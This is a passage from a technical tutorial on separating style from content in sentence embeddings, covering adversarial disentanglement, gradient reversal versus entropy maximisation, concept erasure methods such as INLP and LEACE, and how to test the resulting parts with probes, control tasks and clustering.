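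John and colleagues trained two versions of their autoencoder. The deterministic version encodes each sentence as a single vector. The variational version encodes it as a probability distribution over vectors and adds a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution, which makes the embedding space smoother and the generated sentences more fluent.

### What a classifier could read from each part

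After training, John and colleagues fitted new logistic regression classifiers to predict sentiment from each part. These are the accuracies in the preprint, as percentages:

| Input to the classifier | Yelp, deterministic | Yelp, variational | Amazon, deterministic | Amazon, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner label) | 60.2 | 60.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Content part *c* | 65.8 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
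| Style part *s* | 97.4 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Both parts | 97.4 | 97.4 | 81.9 | 81.0 |

The published version reports the same results to two decimal places, and the two agree apart from rounding.

The 8 numbers in the style part predict a sentence's style as accurately as a separate neural network that takes the sentence as input. That network scored 97% on Yelp and 82% on Amazon. Adding the 128 numbers of the content part doesn't improve the prediction.

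John and colleagues describe the content part as only slightly better than guessing and conclude that "the style space contains style information, whereas the content space does not". This conclusion is overstated for Yelp, where the content part beats guessing by 5.6 and 9.5 points, and hard to defend for Amazon, where the margins are 16.3 and 18.1 points. On Amazon, a simple classifier beats guessing by about 30 points when it uses the style part, so the content part, which should hold no sentiment, gives it more than half that advantage.

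The adversary and the later logistic regression classifier both compute weighted sums of the numbers in *c*, so the adversary could have represented the pattern that the classifier found. The adversary may have learned too slowly to keep up with the encoder, or the weight on its entropy may have been too small to outweigh the other losses.

Another possible explanation is that positive and negative reviews differ in content. A word such as "refund" is part of a review's content, but it probably occurs much more often in negative reviews. The content loss on *c* rewards the encoder for keeping such words, and its weight is three times that of the style adversary's entropy. Training a classifier on the stripped bags of words alone would help to test this explanation. If it also reached 67 to 69%, much of the leakage could come from the difference in content, which overlapping data avoids.

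The table tests only one direction of leakage. The accuracies concern sentiment, so they can't show how much content remained in *s*.

### What each loss contributed

To see which losses mattered, John and colleagues trained versions of the system with some of them removed and had each version reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They joined the content part of a review to the average style part of training sentences with the opposite sentiment, and the decoder generated a new sentence from the combination. Word overlap is the number of words shared by the original and the rewrite, divided by the number that occur in either. Perplexity is lower when a simple statistical language model assigns the rewrite a higher probability, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

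| Losses used in training | Rewrites with the intended sentiment | Word overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.11 | 0.47 | 40 |
| Reconstruction and the style loss on *s* | 0.77 | 0.33 | 41 |
| Reconstruction and the style adversary on *c* | 0.78 | 0.23 | 35 |
| Reconstruction and both style losses | 0.91 | 0.17 | 23 |
| All of the above and both content losses | 0.93 | 0.47 | 32 |

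The first three columns here come from the published version. The preprint gives the sentiment and overlap results to three decimals, and they agree with the published ones. It reports fluency as a log-likelihood instead of a perplexity, so the two sets of fluency numbers aren't comparable.

With reconstruction alone, replacing the style part almost never changed the sentiment, because nothing in that loss pushed the decoder to read sentiment from those 8 numbers. Adding either style loss on its own raised the success rate to nearly 80%. This is a little surprising for the adversarial loss, which is not applied to *s*. The reconstruction loss probably explains it. The decoder still needs sentiment information to choose between "excellent" and "awful", and if the adversary penalizes the encoder for keeping that information in *c*, the encoder can only put it in *s*.

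Using both style losses also cut the word overlap from 0.47 to 0.17 but made the rewrites more fluent, perhaps because the decoder used common phrases that fit almost any restaurant. Adding the content losses restored the overlap to 0.47 without reducing the success rate.

Some of that recovery comes from how it is measured, because word overlap leaves out stopwords and sentiment words and so counts the same words that the content loss trains *c* to keep. Human ratings are more independent evidence. Six people rated Yelp rewrites from 1 to 5 without knowing which system wrote them, and the variational version averaged 3.73 for preserving content. Two earlier systems that usually succeeded in changing the sentiment averaged 3.07 and 3.09.

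The ablation adds both content losses at once, so it can't separate their effects, but John's thesis may offer a hint. Its abstract lists a multi-task objective for classification and two adversarial objectives, but no multi-task objective for the bag of words, and claims only that content preservation is similar to that of earlier systems. The later paper includes that objective and reports better content preservation than most of its competitors. Other things may have changed between the two, but the comparison fits the idea that rewarding *c* for holding content helps preserve it more than penalising *s* for holding it.

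### The same idea with a motivator

Romanov, Rumshisky and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Decomposition of Text Representation*, apply a similar design to two contrasts closer to style in the everyday sense: scientific paper titles versus newspaper headlines, and Shakespeare's plays versus modern English versions of them. A recurrent encoder produces one vector, and two separate layers turn it into a meaning vector and a form vector. An adversary predicts the source from the meaning vector, and a "motivator", which plays the same role as John and colleagues' style classifier, predicts it from the form vector.

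The adversary and the encoder both use the difference between the average scores for the two sources, instead of cross-entropy or entropy. The adversary learns to increase this difference, and the encoder learns to reduce it. Romanov and colleagues assume that both sources express the same range of meanings. This assumption barely holds for their headlines, since newspapers and computer science papers don't often report on the same things.

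The basic design has no loss that keeps meaning out of the form vector. Romanov and colleagues argue that little meaning gets in anyway, because content preservation falls when they shrink the meaning vector and enlarge the form vector. If the form vector held meaning, they reason, shrinking the meaning vector wouldn't reduce preservation. But they measure preservation after replacing the form vector with an average from ten other sentences. This discards any meaning the original form vector held, so preservation would also fall if meaning had leaked into it.

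They tried an additional adversary that predicts a sentence's average word vector from its form vector, after removing the words most typical of each source, and report that it helped. A further test on novels by six authors suggests that the form vectors did contain some content. The vectors grouped by author, but some of the most distinctive sentences contained characters' names.

The meaning vectors were also useful for detecting paraphrases, with an F1 score of 81.38 on a standard test, compared with 74.68 for an ordinary autoencoder. But a plain bag of words, which John and colleagues used as their stand-in for content, scored 80.82. This makes the trained vectors' advantage look small and the stand-in look more reasonable.

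### Entropy maximisation and gradient reversal

John and colleagues train the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uncertain. A common alternative is to train it to make them wrong, by maximising the adversary's loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a way to do this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, where λ is a positive weight. Each training step then updates the adversary to predict the label and the encoder to prevent that, so there is no need to alternate between them.

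Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, write the encoder's update as

θ ← θ − μ (∂*L*task/∂θ − λ ∂*L*adv/∂θ),

where θ stands for the encoder's weights, μ for the size of the step, *L*task for the loss on the wanted task and *L*adv for the adversary's loss. The minus sign before λ does all the work. With a plus sign, training would make the unwanted information easier to find. Ganin and colleagues wanted a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of one type of product to work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection a review came from. For a style split, it would predict formality from the content part.

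The two methods differ most when the adversary is wrong. Suppose the adversary is given the content part of an informal sentence and assigns "formal" a probability of 0.9. Gradient reversal strongly rewards the encoder for this error, but the content part may still fully reveal the style, since an adversary that swapped its two answers would be right. Entropy maximisation penalises a confident wrong answer as much as a confident right one.

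With two labels, let *z* be the adversary's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one. If *p* is the resulting probability of the right label, gradient reversal pushes *z* down with strength 1 − *p* (taking λ as 1), and entropy maximisation pushes it down with strength *z p* (1 − *p*).

| Adversary's probability for the right label | Downward push, gradient reversal | Downward push, entropy maximisation |
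|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

With entropy maximisation, the gradient on the encoder falls to zero when the adversary's predicted probability is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the encoder overshoots, the gradient moves the prediction back towards 0.5. With gradient reversal, the gradient grows as the adversary's prediction gets further from the true label, so the encoder is still pushed in the same direction after passing 0.5. The adversary then learns the new pattern, and the encoder has to reverse course.

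*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares maximising the adversary's loss with maximising entropy in a toy system where the encoder, the adversary and the classifier for the wanted task are each a single number. With the classifier fixed at zero, maximising the adversary's loss makes the other two numbers circle the solution without reaching it, while maximising entropy makes them converge to it. This difference depends on the adversary being linear, since both methods converged when the adversary squared its input.

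They also point out a problem that arises with more than two labels. With three labels, if the adversary assigns the right one a probability of 0.33, its loss is the same whether it assigns the other two 0.17 and 0.5 or 0.33 each. But only the even spread means it has learned nothing. This would matter for the eight Bible translations or the five personality types in PersonageNLG.

Roy and Boddeti tested both objectives by training a new classifier on the finished representation. In one experiment, the network had to recognise 38 people from photographs without encoding which of five directions the light came from. Both versions recognised the right person 89% of the time. The new classifier identified the lighting with 57% accuracy when the encoder had maximised the adversary's loss, and with 40% when it had maximised entropy. On a dataset of personal incomes, where the network had to hide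 gender, the new classifier's accuracies were closer, at 67.7% and 65.5%. These results are for images and tabular data, and come from the researchers who proposed the entropy method, so they are a reason to try it first on text but don't show that it will work better there.

With entropy, the encoder's term also needs no labels, so a researcher could train the formality adversary on labelled pairs and use unlabelled forum posts in the encoder's step.

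Neither method gives much signal when the adversary is almost certain, as the top row of the table suggests. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of learning from few labels, describes the objective behind gradient reversal as vulnerable to vanishing gradients. Ganin and colleagues mention the same difficulty early in training, when the two collections are still easy to tell apart. Gradients can also be too large. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a speech synthesis paper, notes that one unusual example can produce a very large reversed gradient and make learning unstable, and cites earlier work that solved this by capping the gradient's size.

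Researchers still use both approaches. *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces* (2019) applies John and colleagues' losses to grammar and meaning but maximises the adversaries' losses. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction by pushing it towards the uniform distribution. The paper treats this as enough for ordinary attributes but proposes stronger measures for private ones, such as using each example's nearest neighbours to clean its vector.

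### Starting from a pre-trained encoder

To apply these losses to BERT, a researcher can replace the recurrent encoder with BERT's pooled vector of 768 numbers and add two projection heads, small layers that each compute one part from the whole vector. With John and colleagues' sizes of 8 and 128 numbers, two linear heads have about 105,000 adjustable weights in total, compared with many millions in BERT itself.

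Training can leave BERT's weights frozen or update them along with the heads. With frozen weights and linear heads, the content part can only keep or discard directions that already exist in the vector. If formality and some aspect of meaning lie along the same direction, the head has to keep both or lose both. Fine-tuning can rearrange the information first, so it can probably achieve a cleaner split. Dave fine-tunes BERT, so the result describes a modified BERT. Zhang and colleagues compromise by keeping the weights fixed and learning which ones to switch off.

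The bag of words is harder to define when the style is formality, because sentiment words are fairly easy to list and remove, but formality is spread over the vocabulary. The bag for "Gotta see both sides of the story" would contain "see", and the bag for its formal version would contain "consider". A content loss based on these bags would reward *c* for distinguishing the two sentences, while the style adversary would penalise it for doing so.

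A parallel corpus allows a better target, the identity of the paraphrase. In each batch of, say, 64 pairs, the system compares the content part of an informal sentence with those of all 64 formal sentences and converts the similarity scores to probabilities. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct paraphrase. If every sentence had the same content part, each candidate would get a probability of 1/64 and the loss would stay at ln 64 ≈ 4.16. The loss therefore penalises an encoder that removes style by erasing everything.

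An adversary can be trained on the same matching task using the style part, while the encoder is trained to raise the entropy of the adversary's predictions. Because all 64 candidates are formal, the partner's formality doesn't help the adversary identify it.

This target may not require *c* to encode meaning precisely. If the other 63 sentences are about music or divorce, the word "story" may be enough to find the partner. Candidates that differ only slightly in meaning would force *c* to encode more. The choice of examples matters for style embeddings too. Earlier ones learned from looser comparisons, in which content varied along with style, so *StyleDistance* used a large language model to write parallel examples of 40 style features.

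Leaving out the decoder makes training simpler, but it removes the only loss that trains *s* and *c* to preserve the whole sentence. The encoder can then drop a name or a date without penalty if it helps with neither the style label nor the matching task. The decoder's loss also seems to have moved sentiment into *s* in the adversary-only ablation. Without it, an encoder can defeat the style adversary by deleting style from *c* without storing it anywhere else, so the multi-task loss on *s* becomes essential.

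As a partial replacement, Wibisono and Wang train a network to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts, which keeps the information without generating text. But reconstruction can't replace the other losses, as the poor separation of their headlines shows. Without generated text, researchers also can't read rewritten sentences, which often reveal mistakes that don't show up in a single accuracy figure.

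### How training fails and how to notice

A common failure is that the rest of the system ignores one part of the embedding. In a model with a decoder, this shows up when swapping the style part changes nothing, as happened in the ablation with reconstruction alone. Content scores can be misleading because a system that copies its input preserves every word. The preprint of John and colleagues' paper reports that an earlier system reproduced the source sentence exactly 24% of the time. That system had the highest word overlap of those compared on Yelp, 0.67, but changed the sentiment in only 18% of cases. In a model without a decoder, the failure shows up as a multi-task loss that stays at chance level, which is 0.693 for two equally common styles and 4.16 for the matching task with 64 candidates.

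An adversary that is too weak is harder to notice, because the entropy of its predictions is close to the maximum, as it is when training succeeds. One check is to freeze the encoder and keep training the adversary. If the adversary's accuracy climbs, it had fallen behind the encoder, and a new probe may also recover the information. More adversary updates per encoder update or a larger adversary may help. In the theory behind their method, Ganin and colleagues require the adversary to be able to represent every function that the classifier for the wanted task can. By analogy, a linear adversary offers little assurance about a content part that will later be fed to a deeper network.

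Adversarial training can also destroy content along with style. The content loss then rises as the adversary's entropy rises, and the content parts of different sentences become similar. In a system that generates text, the rewrites become fluent but vague or wrong. In one example published by John and colleagues, the deterministic version of their model with all the losses turns a complaint about "a bed of lettuce and spinach with some italian meats and cheeses" into praise for a "beautiful setting" and "german flavors".

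Lowering the adversary's weight can protect content, but lowering it too far lets style back in. Roy and Boddeti note that when the wanted and unwanted information are related, as with beards and gender, the two goals cannot both reach their best values, and the weight only determines how far each falls short. For text, more overlap in content between the styles would weaken this relation and so reduce the conflict.

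Separating style from content can be harder with more labels. In a master's thesis, Czyzycki applied existing methods for sentiment to emotion detection, which has more than two classes. Performance fell significantly, and the learned parts could not be told apart as style and content. This may be partly due to the data, since emotions such as anger and grief often come with particular subjects. Still, the result suggests that weights and sizes tuned for positive and negative reviews may not work for eight translations of the Bible.

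## Testing the parts with classifiers

A researcher has to train new probes on the encoder's style and content parts to find out whether they contain what their names suggest. The adversaries probably do no better than chance by the end of training, but that doesn't establish what the parts contain. John and colleagues trained probes for sentiment, but didn't test either part for content.

### Four probes and their baselines

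Suppose a researcher has split BERT's embeddings using the GYAFC pairs. A probe for content needs a label to predict, and the corpus supplies a rough one, because each sentence comes from either the music or the relationships section of Yahoo Answers. The test then has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute both parts for sentences it did not see in training.
2. Divide these sentences into a training set and a test set for the probes, keeping the two sentences of each pair together.
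3. Train four new probes, which predict formality from the style part, formality from the content part, topic from the style part and topic from the content part.
4. Train the same probes on BERT's original, undivided embedding to see how much information there was to separate.
5. Shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probes and test them again.

A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on test sentences. If it does better, the test has a fault, such as training sentences in the test set. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, repeats the shuffling ten times and averages the scores. The repeats also show roughly how much such scores vary by chance.

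The accuracies in this table are invented, for 2,000 test sentences with equal numbers of each label:

| Input to the probe | Formality (%) | Topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Style part | 87 | 52 |
| Content part | 58 | 90 |
| Undivided embedding | 88 | 92 |
| Content part, shuffled labels | 50 | 51 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 |

This split mostly works. The style part predicts formality almost as well as the whole embedding does, and its 52% accuracy on topic is within the margin of error of chance, about 2.2 points either way for a test of this size. The content part keeps nearly all the information about topic, but it also keeps some about formality. A probe trained on the whole embedding beats guessing at formality by 38 points, and one trained on the content part still beats it by 8, about a fifth as much.

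Other patterns point to different faults. These accuracies are also invented:

| Pattern | Style part (%) | Content part (%) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts predict formality | 87 | 83 | The adversary was too weak, or formal and informal sentences differ in content |
| Neither part predicts formality well | 58 | 52 | The encoder deleted style instead of moving it |
| Only the content part predicts formality | 55 | 86 | Training left the style part unused |
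| Both parts predict topic | 76 | 90 | No loss kept content out of the style part, or one topic attracts more casual writing |
| Neither part predicts topic well | 51 | 62 | Adversarial training destroyed content along with style |

Two rows list a cause that lies in the data. A parallel corpus rules out this cause, but with any other corpus, the researcher should first check how well topic alone predicts formality.

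Step 2 keeps pairs together because splitting them can give a misleading result. If the content part works well, "Gotta see both sides of the story" and its formal rewrite have nearly the same content vector. If the informal sentence is in the probe's training set and the formal one is in the test set, a flexible probe will label the formal sentence informal. Since paired sentences always have opposite style labels, accuracy could then fall far below 50%, and a reader might mistake this for evidence that the content part contains unusually little style information.

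Predicting topic is also a lenient test of content. A content part could pass it and still not distinguish "The chef called the waiter" from "The waiter called the chef". PersonageNLG's lists of facts allow a stricter test, with a separate probe for each fact.

### Why the adversary's failure is not evidence

An adversary may end training at 50% accuracy only because the encoder kept changing how it represented the information faster than the adversary could learn to detect it. A new probe is trained on embeddings that no longer change, and its training can continue for as long as necessary.

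In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a recurrent encoder to predict either the sentiment (positive or negative) of emojis deleted from a tweet or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output, and used gradient reversal to train the encoder to prevent this.

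The race labels come from DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose creators inferred the labels from each author's location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for race, so hiding these labels is close to hiding a style. This makes the study more relevant here than its title suggests. The gender and age labels come from PAN16, a hand-annotated set of 436 Twitter users. Each dataset supplied about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, balanced so that guessing would score 50% on every label.

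After training, they froze the encoder and trained an "attacker", a probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, and the attacker's was 56.0%. With 10,000 development tweets, this difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

| Task the encoder learned | Attribute to hide | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training (%) | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
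|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary finished at around 50% in all four settings, so its score is little help in identifying which of them still leaked. For race in the sentiment task, adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, it cut the advantage only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

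The attacker's accuracy probably understates the leakage, because the attacker was given the same tweets on which the encoder had been trained to hide the attribute. When Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 tweets that were not in the encoder's training data, the attacker's accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. This is a good reason to use unseen sentences for the four probes.

They also asked whether the encoder had merely overfitted, hiding the attributes in its training tweets but not in new ones. If so, an attacker trained and tested only on the training tweets should have failed. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

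### Larger adversaries and more of them

An obvious remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units instead of 300, higher weights on the adversarial loss, and groups of two, three or five adversaries with different starting weights. This table gives the attacker's advantage over guessing, in points, with the best result for each remedy:

| Adversary used in training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
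|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One, standard size and weight | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, larger | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| One, higher weight | 7.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Five adversaries worked better than one in every column, and using five was the only remedy that helped hide race in the sentiment task. But no remedy eliminated the leakage, and combining them brought no improvement. The best results for size and weight are slightly optimistic, because each is the lowest of several measured on the same development tweets.

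Stronger adversaries also made training less stable. With five adversaries, accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the encoder never learned the task. The highest weight gave the best result for age but lowered accuracy on the mention task from 72.5% to 69.0%.

The remedies worked less well when the attribute was correlated with the task label. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which one racial group wrote 80% of the tweets with one sentiment and 20% of those with the other. The attacker, trained and tested on balanced data, reached 60.6% accuracy against the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% against larger adversaries. Using five adversaries lowered its accuracy to 58.6%. The equivalent for style and content is a corpus in which formal and informal sentences tend to cover different topics.

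### Where the leak was

The encoder had two components that could have leaked. One was a table of word vectors, and the other was the recurrent network that read them in order. To locate the leak, Elazar and Goldberg took one encoder trained without an adversary and another trained with five, and exchanged their components. They then trained a new attacker on each combination:

| Recurrent network | Word vectors trained without an adversary | Word vectors trained with five adversaries |
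|---|---|---|
| Trained without an adversary | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Trained with five adversaries | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Changing the recurrent network makes the larger difference in both columns, so Elazar and Goldberg conclude that it causes most of the leakage. The 67.8% is odd, because the better-protected word vectors leaked more than the unprotected ones when combined with the unprotected network. The two components had never been trained together, so the exact figures probably don't mean much. As a check, they trained new sentiment classifiers on the combined encoders. These classifiers scored 65.4% and 60.9%, not far below the originals' 67.5% and 63.8%.

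The word vectors also contributed. Tweets that nearly all the attackers labelled correctly tended to contain rarer words than tweets that half of them labelled correctly. A rare word gets few updates in training, so the adversarial loss may never have removed its association with one group. In other tweets, the grammar revealed the dialect, as in "Going over Bae house". Someone trying to hide formality would face the same two problems with unusual slang and the missing subject in "Gotta see both sides of the story".

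### Removing a label by linear algebra

Elazar and Goldberg both worked on a later method that needs no adversary. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduce iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted label and then deletes the direction that the classifier used. If *w* is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each embedding *x* with

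*x* − (*w* · *x*) *w*,

after which *w* · *x* is 0 for every sentence and the classifier can no longer distinguish them. Other directions may still carry part of the label, so the method trains a second classifier on the edited vectors, deletes its direction, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing.

In one test, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removing gender associations from GloVe word vectors. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which was expected because the method aims only to stop linear classifiers. Another non-linear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so a researcher who had tried only that classifier would have reported complete removal.

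INLP can also delete useful information. When it used 300 linear classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Later work found that fewer deletions are enough. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), delete only the direction between the mean vectors of the two groups. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues went further in *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest edit that achieves this protection. For two styles, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, their formula reduces to

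*r*(*x*) = *x* − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ],

where μ is the mean of all the vectors and δ is the mean of the formal vectors minus the mean of the informal ones. The fraction is a single number that measures how far a sentence lies towards the formal side. The formula moves the sentence back by that amount along δ, so the two styles end up with the same mean.

Belrose and colleagues prove that equal class means are necessary and sufficient to prevent linear prediction. When every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives the same output for every sentence. This holds for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

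If the formal and informal sentences have the same mean vector and the loss is convex, no linear predictor of style can do better than giving every sentence the same output. A linear predictor's average output over the sentences of each style equals its output for that style's mean vector, so the average is the same for both styles. Because the loss is convex, replacing every output with this average can't raise the expected loss.

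They tested the method on BERT's vectors for the same collection of biographies. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, on 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and linear classifiers still beat guessing.

A researcher could apply LEACE to the trained content part to remove any linear trace of formality that the adversary missed. The edit takes a few matrix operations and no further training. But a logistic regression probe then cannot detect formality, at least on the sentences used to compute the edit, so only a non-linear probe can reveal anything new.

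### What a non-linear probe can still find

Suppose a content part has just two numbers and there are four equally common kinds of sentence:

| First number | Second number | Style | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Informal | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Informal | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Formal | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Formal | −1 |

Both styles have the mean (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE removes nothing. Logistic regression gets weights of zero and a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. A probe that multiplies the two numbers identifies the style every time, and a network with a small hidden layer can learn an equivalent rule.

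Even a linear probe can succeed here if it is given only some of the sentences. If the first number encodes topic, with 1 for music and −1 for relationships, then the second number alone gives the style among the music posts. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be undetectable in the vectors across a whole dataset but still detectable among, say, nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on members of a single, randomly chosen class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes protection overall from protection within each class. In the two-by-two test, a researcher should look for formality within each topic as well as across the corpus.

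LEACE's guarantee also concerns loss rather than accuracy. A straight line can separate the point (1, 1) from the other three points and so classify three of the four kinds of sentence correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, so it doesn't find this line. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes a similar gap for AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above another, because a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the classes have equal means.

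### Erasure against non-linear probes

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a label from every non-linear classifier without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could hold the label in encrypted form. They are less worried about this because neural networks seem to encode many features linearly.

Newer methods try to remove non-linear traces too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) minimise a measure of statistical dependence that, under suitable conditions, is zero only when the vector and the label are independent. They test the result with several kinds of non-linear classifier and report the highest accuracy, which is stricter than using a single probe. On BERT vectors from DIAL and the biographies, their method, Obliviator, brought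 accuracy close to chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

Removing a label often removes other information too. With Obliviator, accuracy on the main task fell more when the method had no labels for that task, or when the unwanted attribute was unevenly spread across the task's classes. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger control the strength of erasure by choosing how many dimensions to keep. Probe accuracy approaches chance as that number falls. *MANCE* (2026) notes that Obliviator's edited vector may have a different number of dimensions from the original and so may not fit back into the model.

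Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a design similar to that of John and colleagues. An encoder turns BERT's vector into a smaller description, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that description and the true label. The label replaces the style part, and a penalty on statistical dependence replaces the adversary. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the description is independent of the label, the description holds everything in the original vector except the label.

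New classifiers predicted gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies with about 56% accuracy, which Simai and colleagues describe as roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of protection, the two versions of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% and 61%. The 74% is a large improvement, although the method seems to reduce profession accuracy more than LEACE does.

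The proof assumes that the label is independent of everything else worth keeping, much as Wibisono and Wang's does. Simai and colleagues also say that training on a finite dataset may not reach the ideal conditions. So for now, a researcher can prove that linear predictors won't recover the label, or show that the non-linear probes tried so far recover little of it. Simai and colleagues repeat Elazar and Goldberg's warning that a classifier trained later may recover what adversarial training seemed to remove.

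### When the probe does the work

These results all favour powerful probes, but powerful probes can mislead too. If the words in a sentence are easy to identify from its vector, a large enough probe can learn during training which words are formal. Its accuracy then confirms that formality can be learned from the words, but is weak evidence of how the vector represents style.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT that also gives each word a context-dependent vector. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A random assignment has no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined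 selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Almost all of its extra power went into memorising, which the real task didn't need. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped restrain the probe. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular method but made no useful difference.

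Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored slightly higher only because probes can identify words more easily from it.

This control task needs adapting for sentence vectors. Words recur, but few sentences do, so memorising random labels for training sentences doesn't help a probe label new ones. The control has to preserve whatever structure a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that structure was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. For a style probe, a researcher could shuffle formality labels only among sentences on the same topic. If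 the probe does as well with these labels as with the real ones, it is relying on topic.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe, since the representation may also hold information that makes those labels easier to learn. In that study, a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although a different comparison had suggested the opposite. The paper's objection to treating selectivity as an exact measurement seems fair, but a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

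The best probe for the two-by-two test depends on whether accuracy should be high or at chance. A linear probe is more convincing where accuracy should be high, such as for formality in the style part, because it shows that a simple program could use the information, though not that BERT itself does. Where accuracy should be at chance, the researcher should try several strong probes and report the best score, as Akbari and colleagues do. Memorisation is less of a worry there, since a probe can't consistently beat chance on new sentences unless the vector holds something related to the label. In the invented table, the style part's 87% would therefore mean most if it came from a linear probe, and the content part's 58% if it were the best score from several non-linear probes.

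## Testing the parts with clustering and retrieval

Reimers and Gurevych found that BERT's raw vectors did well with a trained classifier but badly when compared whole by cosine similarity. The style part of an embedding can have the same problem. If formality accounts for only a little of the difference between vectors, a classifier can detect it perfectly while a similarity search returns sentences that match in some other respect.

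A style part could have just two numbers. The first is 1 for formal sentences and −1 for informal ones. The second, which training should have removed, is 5 for music and −5 for relationships. A linear probe can label the style of every sentence correctly using only the first number. But an informal sentence about music, at (−1, 5), is 2 units from the formal sentences about music and 10 units from the informal sentences about relationships. The cosine similarities are 0.92 and −0.92. An algorithm that splits these sentences into two groups by distance will therefore group them by topic.

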